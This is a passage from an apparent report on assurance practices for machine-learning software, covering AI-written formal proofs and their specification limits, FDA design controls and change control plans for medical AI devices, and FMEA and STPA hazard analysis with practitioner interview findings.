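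Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) describes a range of methods in use at Amazon. By then, many teams had moved to P, a modelling language closer to ordinary programming than TLA+. Amazon had also built a tool that compares logs from running systems with a P model, which helps find where the code departs from the design. It kept full proof for a few critical components, such as the software that decides who may access what. Amazon thus scaled assurance to risk, which seems a sensible way to use a limited number of experts.

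Automation can also keep proofs up to date. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, which Amazon hosts on its research site, describes volunteers proving that parts of the Rust programming language's standard library are free of certain memory errors. Their tools run as part of the project's routine automated checks, so proofs can be rechecked as the code changes.

### Proofs written by AI

The classic example of full proof is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At 230 working days a year, that is about half a day of expert work per line of code. Hardly any commercial team could put in that much work, and a machine learning team that rewrites its code every day certainly couldn't.

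AI has greatly reduced the labor of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

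The project took the properties to be proved from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Claude proved that each test program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker confirmed every step. Reusing the tests avoided the slow work of writing a specification, because someone had already decided what each test should show.

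The comparison with seL4 is also uneven, because the new proofs establish less. The seL4 proof showed that the code does what a detailed specification says it should. The new proofs show only that 239 test programs don't crash, cause a memory error or fail a built-in check, and they apply to a model of one type of processor running one task at a time. A library could return wrong results for every input and still pass, unless the test checked the results. Even so, memory errors are a major source of security holes, and the proofs rule them out for every input within those limits, which fuzzing can't do.

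Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a human guided another agent in writing the specifications.

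### Deciding what to prove

Human code review could become much less important if proofs become easy to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that an AI system should prove its code correct instead of having people read it, and that it hardly matters if the system invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof. He is right about the proof, and using a checker also solves the problem of an AI reviewer sharing the author's blind spots when checking the argument. But the checker can't establish that the proved property is the one people wanted.

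A compression library shows how easily a property can fall short. kirancodes, in *Who Watches the Watchers*, quotes one of the main theorems proved about it, which amounts to this:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for any x smaller than 1 gigabyte

This is a useful guarantee that no file will come back damaged. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what happens when someone gives the decompressor a malicious file that the compressor never produced. Someone has to think of each of these properties and state it as a separate theorem.

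Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, therefore identify writing specifications and choosing assumptions as the bottleneck. Their employer sells help with this work, but the Signal project supports their view. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. At the rate Fagan's inspectors read code, one person would need 208 hours to study them. That is far less time than reading millions of lines would take, but it is still five weeks of careful work that few people are qualified to do.

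Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the properties proved instead. Older projects such as seL4 earned trust partly through years of outside scrutiny, and still turned out to have bugs. AI now produces proofs much faster than the small community of reviewers can examine what they mean. A company could truthfully advertise thousands of proved properties even if none of them prevented the failures its users care about.

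Many bugs break rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely cause the failures automated tools detect. It tests four ways of finding them with AI, and the simplest worked best. AI can therefore help look for violations of unwritten rules, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the code has none.

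Trained models make the difficulty much worse. A team trains a model to recognize pedestrians because nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels show one. To prove that the model recognizes pedestrians, the team would need that very rule as its specification. It could prove something narrower, for example that small changes to an image never change the model's answer. If f is the model, x an image and ε the largest change allowed, the property is

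f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ differs from x by at most ε.

A model that answers "pedestrian" for every image satisfies this property. Even a narrow property can be hard to state for a language model. Whether an answer gives dangerous help depends on what its words mean and what the reader already knows and plans to do, so developers mostly rely on testing the model's behavior.

The ordinary software around a model is a better target. A team can state exactly which files an agent may open, or require that no test example appears in the training data. In the study by Suh and colleagues, a one-line check could have stopped the agent from capping a sample at 20 instead of 2,000. The reversed training labels that a reviewer caught in the autonomous-vehicle code would have been harder to detect automatically. The program ran normally, so it would have passed a proof that it never crashes, and an automatic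 check could have caught the mistake only if someone had first recorded what each label was supposed to mean.

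## Medical device software and the line between research and design

A company that sells a medical device must write down what the device is supposed to do and produce evidence that it does so, even if the device is a trained model. In the United States these rules, known as design controls, took effect in 1997, decades before any law on frontier AI. The process is heavyweight, but the rules barely apply to early research, so they are a good test of the idea that a team can experiment freely and do the full assurance at the promotion point.

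### From a user's need to a finished device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, found that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, according to *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training presentation by Tartal, an FDA official. This was a judgment about rules that didn't exist yet, so it explains why Congress authorized them in 1990 but doesn't measure their effect. The controls apply to all moderate- and high-risk devices, and to low-risk devices automated with software.

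Suppose a company wants to sell a model that reads brain scans and flags bleeding. The process starts with a user need, which here is for radiologists in emergency departments to see the scans with bleeds first. This need is too vague to test, so the company turns it into design inputs, which are measurable requirements. One input might be that the model flags at least 95% of scans that show a bleed of 5 milliliters or more. Inputs must be unambiguous and must not conflict. Tartal's example of a faulty input is a portable device weight of "3 lb ± 1 kg", which mixes two units. The bleed requirement has a less obvious gap because it doesn't specify who decides whether a scan shows a bleed, so the company might add that two out of three specialists must agree.

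Design outputs are the results of the design work, which here include the trained model, the code around it and the instructions for use. Verification checks whether the outputs meet the inputs. Suppose the model flags 194 of 200 new scans with bleeds, or 97%. With so few scans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%. The model passes if the score itself only has to reach 95%, but fails if the whole interval has to be above 95%. The rules therefore require a written verification plan that includes the acceptance criteria and the statistical methods.

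Validation checks whether the device meets the user's need in practice. In Tartal's summary, verification shows that "I made the device correctly" and validation that "I made the correct device". The model could pass verification and still fail validation if, for example, it displayed its warnings in a window that night-shift radiologists never opened.

At planned points, people from different parts of the company review the design. One of them might mention that many emergency departments use older scanners that take thicker slices. That would become a new input, and the team would have to test for it. The team records all of this in a design file, long known as the design history file, which also covers changes made after the device goes on sale. An inspector should be able to pick any requirement and find the test that checked it.

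Since 2 February 2026, the US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard for device makers, in place of most of FDA's own wording. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar. ISO 13485 covers all kinds of devices, including software, and a separate standard, IEC 62304, adds detail about software. *Continuous Design Control for Machine Learning in Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and Mikkonen, 2022) explains how IEC 62304 works. Developers break the requirements into smaller ones and the program into smaller parts, until they reach units they don't divide further. They then test the units, the combinations of units and the whole system. The standard also covers maintenance and the management of software risks.

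This scheme treats a trained model as a single unit. A unit of ordinary software is usually small enough for an engineer to read and understand, but nobody can check a trained model by reading it. Dividing the program into units therefore helps least with the model, which may do most of the device's work.

### Where research ends

Tartal tells manufacturers that design controls are "not intended to apply to feasibility studies or proof of concept". FDA recommends starting them as research ends, once the company has shown that the idea can work. The company must start them before it begins a clinical evaluation of the device or asks FDA for permission to sell it. Companies are expected to document their process clearly enough to show where research stops and design begins.

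This means researchers don't have to assure experiments they will throw away. It also deals sensibly with harm during research, because the obligation begins when patients are exposed to the device, even if the company is years from selling it. Testing a model in the care of real patients is more likely to injure someone than training 200 models on old scans.

The arrangement works well when research produces knowledge and the company then designs the product from scratch. An engineer who has shown that a new kind of pump works can discard the prototype. According to *Fostering reproducibility, reusability, and technology transfer in health informatics*, academic software researchers likewise usually pass on their method and know-how to industry, while their code and planning documents are discarded. The manufacturer then has to create the design records itself, which adds considerable time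 and work.

With machine learning, the company often wants to sell the model the researchers built. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, note that regulators scrutinize the training data, the training procedure and the final model, because all three affect how the device behaves. By the time design controls begin, researchers have already chosen which patients to include and how to label their scans. These are design decisions, but nobody was required to record or review them when they were made.

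The company could train the model again from scratch under design controls. This would give it a proper record of the training, but it wouldn't restore test data that the researchers had already used up. Suppose they tried 200 models, each of which really catches 93% of bleeds, and scored them all on the same 200 scans. If the models made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would probably catch about 195 bleeds:

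195/200 = 97.5%

The company's model would then score comfortably above the 95% requirement without actually meeting it. Similar models tend to miss the same scans, so the effect would be smaller in practice. Even so, a fair verification needs scans that weren't used in the research. Setting some aside at the start takes little effort, while collecting new ones later could take months.

Delaying risk analysis can also make hazards more expensive to fix. FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) describes an x-ray system that used software to control how long patients were exposed. The manufacturer analyzed the risks late in development and found several failures that could give patients too much radiation. Because the design was nearly complete, the manufacturer had to add an expensive backup timer. The earlier estimate of three days to reconstruct the records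 of a surviving experiment doesn't include redesign work like this.

### Oravizio

*Towards Regulatory-Compliant MLOps* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2021) describes a team that had to turn research into a regulated product, Oravizio. The software estimates a patient's risk of infection, repeat surgery or death after a hip or knee replacement, to help the patient and surgeon decide whether to operate. Solita, a Finnish software company, developed it with a hospital that specializes in these operations. Oravizio has a CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union. The team therefore worked under EU law rather than the FDA's rules, although Solita's software process followed both ISO 13485 and IEC 62304.

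The project began as a study of whether the hospital's records could predict these risks. Data scientists gathered more than 30,000 patient records from various computer systems, some already retired. They narrowed over 750 variables to a small set and tried several kinds of model, training them on operations from 2008 to 2015 and testing them on operations from 2016 to 2018. The decision to make a commercial product came only during this research.

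Solita had a certified quality system for ordinary software, with reviewed requirements and formal approval of each release. The machine learning work was much less organized. The data scientists did every step at least partly by hand and ran scripts for the repetitive parts on their own machines. Only a few accredited people could use the hospital's restricted computers, while the software developers and risk managers worked in Solita's separate environment. The two groups shared scripts through version control, but the data scientists handed over the trained model through a network drive.

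The team didn't consider this a problem, because it was small and its members worked closely together. It also didn't expect to retrain the models often. But a second round of training with 45,000 records improved the models' performance somewhat, which made retraining look worthwhile and the manual process harder to accept.

Stricter EU rules were also on the way, so after releasing version 1.0 the partners examined how Oravizio had been built and where the process fell short. They designed an automatic retraining system that would run inside the hospital. It checks that new data have the expected format and values, and stops for a person to investigate if they don't. Otherwise it trains a model, tests it on reserved data, compares the results with those of the last accepted model and writes a validation report. Solita receives the model and the report without needing access to the patient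 records.

Stirbu and colleagues later worked out a similar way to produce the rest of the design documentation. In their proposal, the ordinary code review of each change also serves as the design control, and risk managers join the review. The requirement behind the change is the design input, and the new code, data and model are the outputs. A file that accompanies the model records its risks, its test results and the reasons for considering the training data adequate, and software turns this file into a report for the regulator. This is an attractive way to build a heavy process into tools people already use, but nobody had deployed the prototype, so there is no evidence yet on whether risk managers would review frequent small changes carefully.

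Oravizio had earned its CE mark despite the manual research process, and Granlund and colleagues don't report any mistakes that the process failed to catch. The main weakness they found was that the work was hard to repeat. They still think researchers need freedom to work by trial and error, but they recommend planning ahead in case an experiment succeeds, ideally by automating retraining and testing during the research. They don't say how long the later work took, so we can't tell from this case whether preparing earlier would have saved time.

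### What a hospital's data scientists had not written down

Hospitals also build models for their own use, and EU rules that took effect in 2021 require them to do so under an appropriate quality management system. *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software* (Lagerburg, van den Boorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Amsterdam hospital applied its system to a prediction model. The hospital had based the system on ISO 13485 and had previously used it only for physical devices, such as surgical guides. The model was the data scientists' first piece of medical software, though they already followed a structured method for developing and documenting their work.

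The data scientists' existing documents met 32% of the applicable requirements, partly met another 23%, and did not address the remaining 45%. They included a test protocol and a validation report, but no risk analysis, design criteria or plan for training users. They recorded how well the model worked but not what might happen if it was wrong or misused. Better experiment logs wouldn't have filled that gap, because the missing analysis needed input from the doctors and medical physicists who joined the project.

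Lagerburg and colleagues concluded that a team with an organized way of working could meet the requirements "without too much effort", though they didn't report the hours. The hospital made this easier by accepting the data scientists' own documents where they contained the right information, rather than making anyone copy them into its standard forms. This reduced the clerical work while keeping the substance of the process.

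An outside auditor was less satisfied and questioned how the team had validated the software without IEC 62304. The hospital replied that ISO 13485 and the data scientists' own method covered the same ground, but acknowledged that IEC 62304 gives more guidance on some steps. The question was fair, because a general quality system can establish that software was validated without giving much detail on how to do it. This is also a single project, described by the people who ran it. The team had a working quality system and specialists from several departments, which many academic groups lack.

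### Lighter rules for factory and office software

FDA has reduced the paperwork for some software, but not for software in medical devices. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers programs that companies use to manufacture devices or run their quality systems. The company with the brain-scan model could follow this guidance for the program that tracks customer complaints, but it would still have to verify and validate the model under design controls. FDA finalized the guidance in September 2025. According to Medmarc's *FDA’s Software Assurance Guidance Emphasizes Risk Management*, the February 2026 version updated the text to match the new quality rules.

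A manufacturer asks whether the failure of each feature of a program could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. For example, a program might automatically order materials and deliver them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them, that person should catch a wrong delivery, so the risk isn't high. If the program also does the checking, the risk is high, and the manufacturer might write detailed test cases with expected results. For lower-risk features, a tester can explore the program without a script and note any problems.

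The records can be short. FDA's sample record for a spreadsheet that collects and graphs data on faulty products includes the spreadsheet's purpose, the reason the risk is low and five things the tester checked. The tester found that typing text into a number field caused an error, so the company changed the field to accept only numbers and tested it again. The record ends with the tester's name and the date. FDA also recommends relying on logs that software already keeps instead of screenshots or paper copies.

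This seems a sensible way to avoid putting as much effort into a spreadsheet as into a machine that sterilizes implants. Its main weakness is that manufacturers rate the risks themselves, and a low rating may depend on a human check. If the ordering program is right a thousand times in a row, the person checking its deliveries may stop looking closely. The program would then pose a high risk, but the low rating would still be on record.

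### Approving model updates in advance

FDA's other change does apply to devices. A company has generally needed new permission for a significant change to a device, which discourages it from improving a model with new data. Congress addressed this in 2022 by authorizing predetermined change control plans, which companies submit along with the original device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in a legal summary of FDA's August 2025 guidance on AI devices, stress that the company must follow the authorized plan.

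The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the brain-scan model, a plan might allow retraining on scans from additional hospitals, as long as the new version still caught 95% of bleeds in a fresh test. It wouldn't allow the company to extend the model to skull fractures or to let it keep learning on its own after release. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for new uses or autonomous learning.

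The developers of Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have already used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the updated model had to meet the same overall targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it classifies correctly). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the developers had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

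The fixed targets matter because "no worse" normally allows a small margin. If each update may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could reduce accuracy by 10 points without any of them failing. Fibresolve's targets prevent this for patients overall, but its comparisons for particular groups use the previous version, so a gradual decline within a group would be harder to notice. A careful plan would also set a minimum for each group.

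Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorized plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined, but in both, most devices have no plan.

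Dabek and colleagues saw this as a missed opportunity and couldn't identify the barriers. One barrier may be that a company has to know in advance what it will want to change and how it will test the result. Teams that improve models by trial and error often don't know this. Other teams may not expect to retrain their models often, as Oravizio's team didn't at first. The company has to write the plan before it knows whether it will need it, so a lighter process can go unused even when it would save work later.

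### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give some idea of how well FDA's review works for AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearing the device, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the same main route. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

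*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank considerably once the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost entirely.

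Hardware may explain part of the raw difference. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware. Some recalls in both studies, such as those for physical hazards, had nothing to do with a model's predictions.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because somebody has to notice a fault first. Lee and colleagues found far more recalls among publicly traded companies and suggested that investors might be pushing them to launch too quickly, but these companies may also have more customers who notice problems. A model can also get worse gradually as patients or scanners change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this, because gradual decline isn't a reportable event.

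Neither study compared devices with and without change control plans, so they can't show whether approving updates in advance is safe. But they give modest support to critics who think the FDA asks for too little evidence in the first place. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next, since the existing device may never have had a rigorous clinical test either. A change control plan that holds updates to the original standard will preserve any weakness in that standard.

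Supporters of lighter review reply that delay can harm patients too. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed change control plans, reviews could hold up improvements that would benefit patients. This is a good argument for letting companies improve a model that already works, but a weaker one for skipping the clinical study that would show whether a model works.

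The wider debate is unresolved. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as somewhat deregulatory in certain cases, while Congress has asked the agency whether it needs more power to monitor devices after release. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring clinical tests before release or issuing clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence. Expiring clearances would let companies release devices quickly and still give them a strong reason to finish the evaluation, but doctors would be using the devices on patients before anyone had shown that they helped.

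## Hazard analysis methods offered to machine learning practitioners

Medical-device companies must analyze how their products could hurt people, but many machine learning teams have no such obligation. Even the well-organized data scientists at the Amsterdam hospital had not written a risk analysis. Researchers have therefore offered these teams methods from aircraft and nuclear engineering for hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Several interview studies record what people in the industry thought of such methods and why they found this kind of work hard. Google has adopted one of the methods, mainly to keep its services running rather than for machine learning research.

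### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out its steps. A team lists what each part of a system has to do and how each part could fail. For each failure, the team works out the effect, the cause and how anyone would detect it, and scores all three from 1 to 10. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

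risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score has to mean that the failure is hard to detect, or the most easily caught failures would look the most dangerous. (Rismani and colleagues describe this scale the other way round.)

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and the model treats a gap in employment as a lack of experience. Qualified people who took time off to raise children never get an interview, which the team rates 7 for severity. The model learned this from past hiring decisions, so it probably happens often (6). Nobody reads rejected applications, so it is very hard to detect (9). The team also considers a file reader that can't open some scanned applications. This is just as bad for the applicant (7), but it is less common (4) and easy to detect because the program logs an error each time (2).

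Employment gap: 7 × 6 × 9 = 378

Unreadable file: 7 × 4 × 2 = 56

The team should deal with the employment gap first, but the numbers are less exact than they look. If the team can't tell how often the model penalizes gaps, and any score from 2 to 9 seems plausible, the gap's result could be anywhere from 126 to 567. Multiplying the scores can also give a catastrophic failure a low priority. A catastrophic failure (10) that is very rare (1) and moderately hard to detect (5) scores only 50, less than the unreadable file.

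### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, argued that accidents often happen when every part of a system works as designed but the parts interact badly. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of this idea. It has no scores. For the screening model, the four steps might go like this:

1. Losses and hazards. The team names what it wants to avoid, such as qualified people losing a fair chance at a job. It then describes the hazard, a condition that could lead to that loss. Here, the hazard is that the company rejects qualified applicants without anyone noticing.
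2. Control structure. The team draws who or what controls what, and what information comes back. A hiring manager sets the cut-off score, the model sorts the applications, and recruiters interview the people above the cut-off.
3. Unsafe control actions. The team considers four ways each action could be unsafe. An action may be missing (the model never scores an application), wrong (it rejects a qualified person), badly timed (the manager raises the cut-off after some applicants have already passed), or too long or short (the cut-off stays in force after the job's requirements change).
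4. Loss scenarios. The team works out how each unsafe action could come about. The manager might judge the model by how well its chosen applicants do in interviews. Rejected applicants have no interviews, so the manager never learns about the good ones and may raise the cut-off even further.

No component breaks in that last scenario, so a team listing component failures could easily overlook it. Having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications would supply the missing information.

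A similar gap caused an outage at Google in 2021, as its engineers describe in an article for USENIX. One program automatically reduced the computing quota of services that weren't using all of it. For one important service, it received a usage figure that was much too low, so it scheduled a drastic cut. To give people time to object, the system waited several weeks before making the cut, but it never notified anyone.

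### Thirty practitioners' first impressions

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine advised or reviewed projects, eight were managers and two were engineers. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair treatment of particular groups, but none had expertise in safety engineering. Most interviews lasted about an hour. In the second half, the interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tire as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer and participant then discussed each method for ten minutes, and the interviewer asked the participant to talk through applying it to a system they had assessed before.

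Participants liked the methods' structure. Their existing assessments varied from project to project and often started with free-form brainstorming. A few noticed that FMEA resembled exercises they already did, and many appreciated that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. Participants also wanted to use both methods earlier in development, while the design could still change.

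Some of the participants' objections concerned the methods themselves. FMEA gave them no systematic way to consider how people would interact with the model. It also requires a list of functions, and one researcher pointed out that a large model has no clear internal boundaries between functions. Another said that with many social harms you can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 90%, which makes an occurrence score little better than a guess. Participants also wondered how either method would work for a language model with no single intended use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA that covers failures in data, tools and organizations as well as in the model. This helps with the missing boundaries, but it doesn't make occurrence scores easier to estimate.

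Other objections concerned the companies. A product manager thought the methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need "an entirely new type of person". Product teams earned credit for launches and researchers for papers, so both could see risk assessment as a delay. STPA seemed the harder of the two to introduce, because it was less familiar and required more coordination between teams. Participants were interested in trying it only if they saw concrete evidence that it worked.

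These were first impressions, and nobody had used the methods on a live project. In ten minutes, participants could see that a method looked orderly, but not how tedious it would become with use. They also assessed risks as their job, and only two were engineers, so a typical research team would probably have been less enthusiastic.

### Using STPA on real systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a model that warns of infection in premature babies, a system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and tools that generate images for storyboards. The steps transferred fairly well, but gathering the information took a lot of work. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers monthly for eight months. The image tools required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

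The image tools had so many possible uses that "use of the demo" was too vague to analyze, so the researchers examined the making and publishing of one storyboard. This partly answers the worry about general-purpose models, but a company would need a separate analysis for each important use and would have to guess which uses are important. The researchers checked the hazards they found against published research and with experts, but these checks don't show that the analysis would have prevented any harm.

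Google's engineers report that an STPA analysis takes them "engineer-weeks" and that they have found hundreds of ways their systems could fail. If one analysis takes three weeks, or 15 working days, analyzing all 200 experiments in the earlier example would take 3,000 working days, and the ten survivors would take 150. STPA at that scale belongs at the promotion point or later.

A shorter version of the analysis can be done before a system is built. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes asking developers for an hour and a half of their time to examine a program that would add road closures to Google Maps. Everyone had approved the design, but the developers hadn't built it yet. The session found about three gaps. One was that the program would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add only the differences. If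 an addition failed, the next comparison would find nothing new, so the closure would never appear and Google might send drivers into a parade.

Google also relaxed the method. Strict STPA requires engineers to deal with every scenario they find, while Klein's team weighs how many ways a loss could happen against the cost of preventing it. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one of the workshop's instructors has spent five years applying STPA and a related method to dozens of Google's internal systems. This is Google's own account, and it doesn't establish how many of the scenarios would have happened, but it does show that software engineers in a commercial company will do hazard analysis.

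### Five reasons for not doing the work

The reasons practitioners give for neglecting risk assessment fall roughly into five groups: lack of time, unclear benefit, poor fit with the work, lack of authority and lack of skill.

Lack of time is a recurring obstacle. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for finding unfair treatment of groups. One software engineer told them "I get paid to go fast" and said competitors released something every week. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners about their projects' assumptions. One scientist's team lacked the "bandwidth" to check everything, so it assumed the data were correct.

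However, whether a team has time depends partly on its priorities. A product manager in the checklist study said that busy teams first dropped whatever wasn't an official process. Many participants wanted a formal process because it would protect time for work they already considered important.

The evidence for unclear benefit is more modest but still convincing. Some people wanted proof that STPA worked, and another product manager told Madaio and colleagues that fairness work wouldn't improve any of the team's main measures and that it was hard to prove it helped users. The doubt was reasonable, since Madaio and colleagues hadn't yet tried the checklist on real projects. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later examined how 13 practitioners would adapt the checklist to their own work. Three had used it before, but the study covered the effort of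 adapting it, not whether it reduced harm.

The 2024 participants had to work out what a general checklist meant for their own product, which is evidence of poor fit, and colleagues and employers undervalued this work. The original draft of Madaio and colleagues' checklist had six stages of six to fourteen items each, making it more than twice as long as the 19-item surgical checklist they mention. At the urging of participants in their study, they tied the stages to moments when teams already paused.

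Researchers rarely stop to examine an assumption when they make it. A technical lead told Mothilal and colleagues that the team took some things for granted until a model did surprisingly well, and then looked for leakage, meaning information in the training data that the model won't have in real use. This check takes no effort until something looks odd, but an error that improves results by a believable amount will never trigger it. Teams also recorded assumptions informally, so a later reviewer might not know what to question.

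Lack of authority is a well-supported explanation for why these processes struggle to take hold. Some assessors interviewed by Rismani and colleagues had no power to act on what they found, and where ethics review was optional, teams adopted it unevenly. In the checklist study, people worried that raising fairness problems would hurt their careers. One participant was encouraged by a chief technology officer to think about ethics but had no way to make a thousand colleagues do it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 people in the EU, held between April and December 2025, about legal requirements for data quality. A data analyst recalled that the data team thought the legal department was reviewing certain procedures, while the legal department thought the data team was in charge.

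A heavier process can help teams act on problems before release. A participant in the checklist study remembered when teams released products even though people with disabilities couldn't use some features. Once the company had an accessibility checklist, a single person could insist on a review, and teams began to delay releases over accessibility problems.

Some engineers also felt unqualified to define social risks, and a participant in the checklist study said that people wanted to do the right thing but didn't know what to ask. Training can provide some of the missing skills, as Google's workshops suggest, but it is harder to supply knowledge of the people a system affects, who may live in countries where nobody on the team has worked.

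These studies can't rank the five reasons, because they relied on interviews with small groups of people with a particular interest in the subject and didn't measure how much each reason mattered. The reasons also overlap. One data scientist told Wang and Groth about spending weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report explaining the team's technical work in plain language. This complaint is about both time and fit, because the team's tools recorded what had changed but not why, and someone had to reconstruct the explanation by hand.

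### A methodology that developers had to use

Riemenschneider, Hardgrave and Davis (2002) measured some of these beliefs in a larger group. The University of Arkansas' *RESISTANCE IS FUTILE*, a press release about their study, describes a large company whose developers had no prescribed way of working until it designed its own methodology, a standard set of steps for developing software. The company trained developers in it for six weeks, then instructed them in writing to use it. Six weeks later, 128 developers answered a questionnaire about their beliefs and whether they intended to use the methodology.

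Usefulness was the strongest predictor of software developers' intention to follow a methodology. Compatibility with existing practices, social pressure, complexity and the company's mandate also helped predict it. *Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies* (Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider, 2003) lists all of these factors except complexity as direct influences.

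These factors match the interviews quite well. Usefulness corresponds to unclear benefit, compatibility to fit, and complexity roughly to skill, while social pressure and the mandate both relate to authority. Time isn't on the list, perhaps because developers who thought a methodology would slow them down also rated it less useful. The result suggests that a company can't rely on an order alone to get a process adopted, and that showing developers how the process helps them may do more than simplifying it.

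But the survey measured intentions at one company. Developers whose employer has just ordered them to use a methodology may overstate their willingness, and those who do intend to follow it may still fill in its forms without thinking. The survey therefore gives some evidence about whether developers would use the methodology, but none about whether they would apply it thoughtfully or what effect it would have.

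### Reluctance and incentives

Hardgrave concluded from the survey that developers who are paid for their own output have no interest in adopting a methodology that helps the company but slows them down. Suppose a hazard analysis takes c hours of a researcher's time and prevents B hours' worth of harm on average, of which the researcher would have borne a share s.

Worth doing overall: B > c

Worth doing for the researcher: sB > c

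With c = 60, B = 300 and s = 10%, the researcher spends 60 hours on the analysis to avoid 30 hours' worth of harm, while everyone else gains 270 hours. The researcher can therefore reasonably refuse, even though this is bad for everyone else. A talk about the importance of safety wouldn't change these numbers. The company could shorten the analysis to less than 30 hours, or give the researcher enough credit to make up the difference.

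Google's reliability engineers, whose job is to prevent outages, took up a method that seemed culturally alien to people at product companies. Facebook's developers ignored Infer's nightly warnings but fixed most of those they saw during code review, although the two sets of warnings were partly about different bugs. Both comparisons are imperfect, but they suggest that reluctance depends heavily on circumstances.

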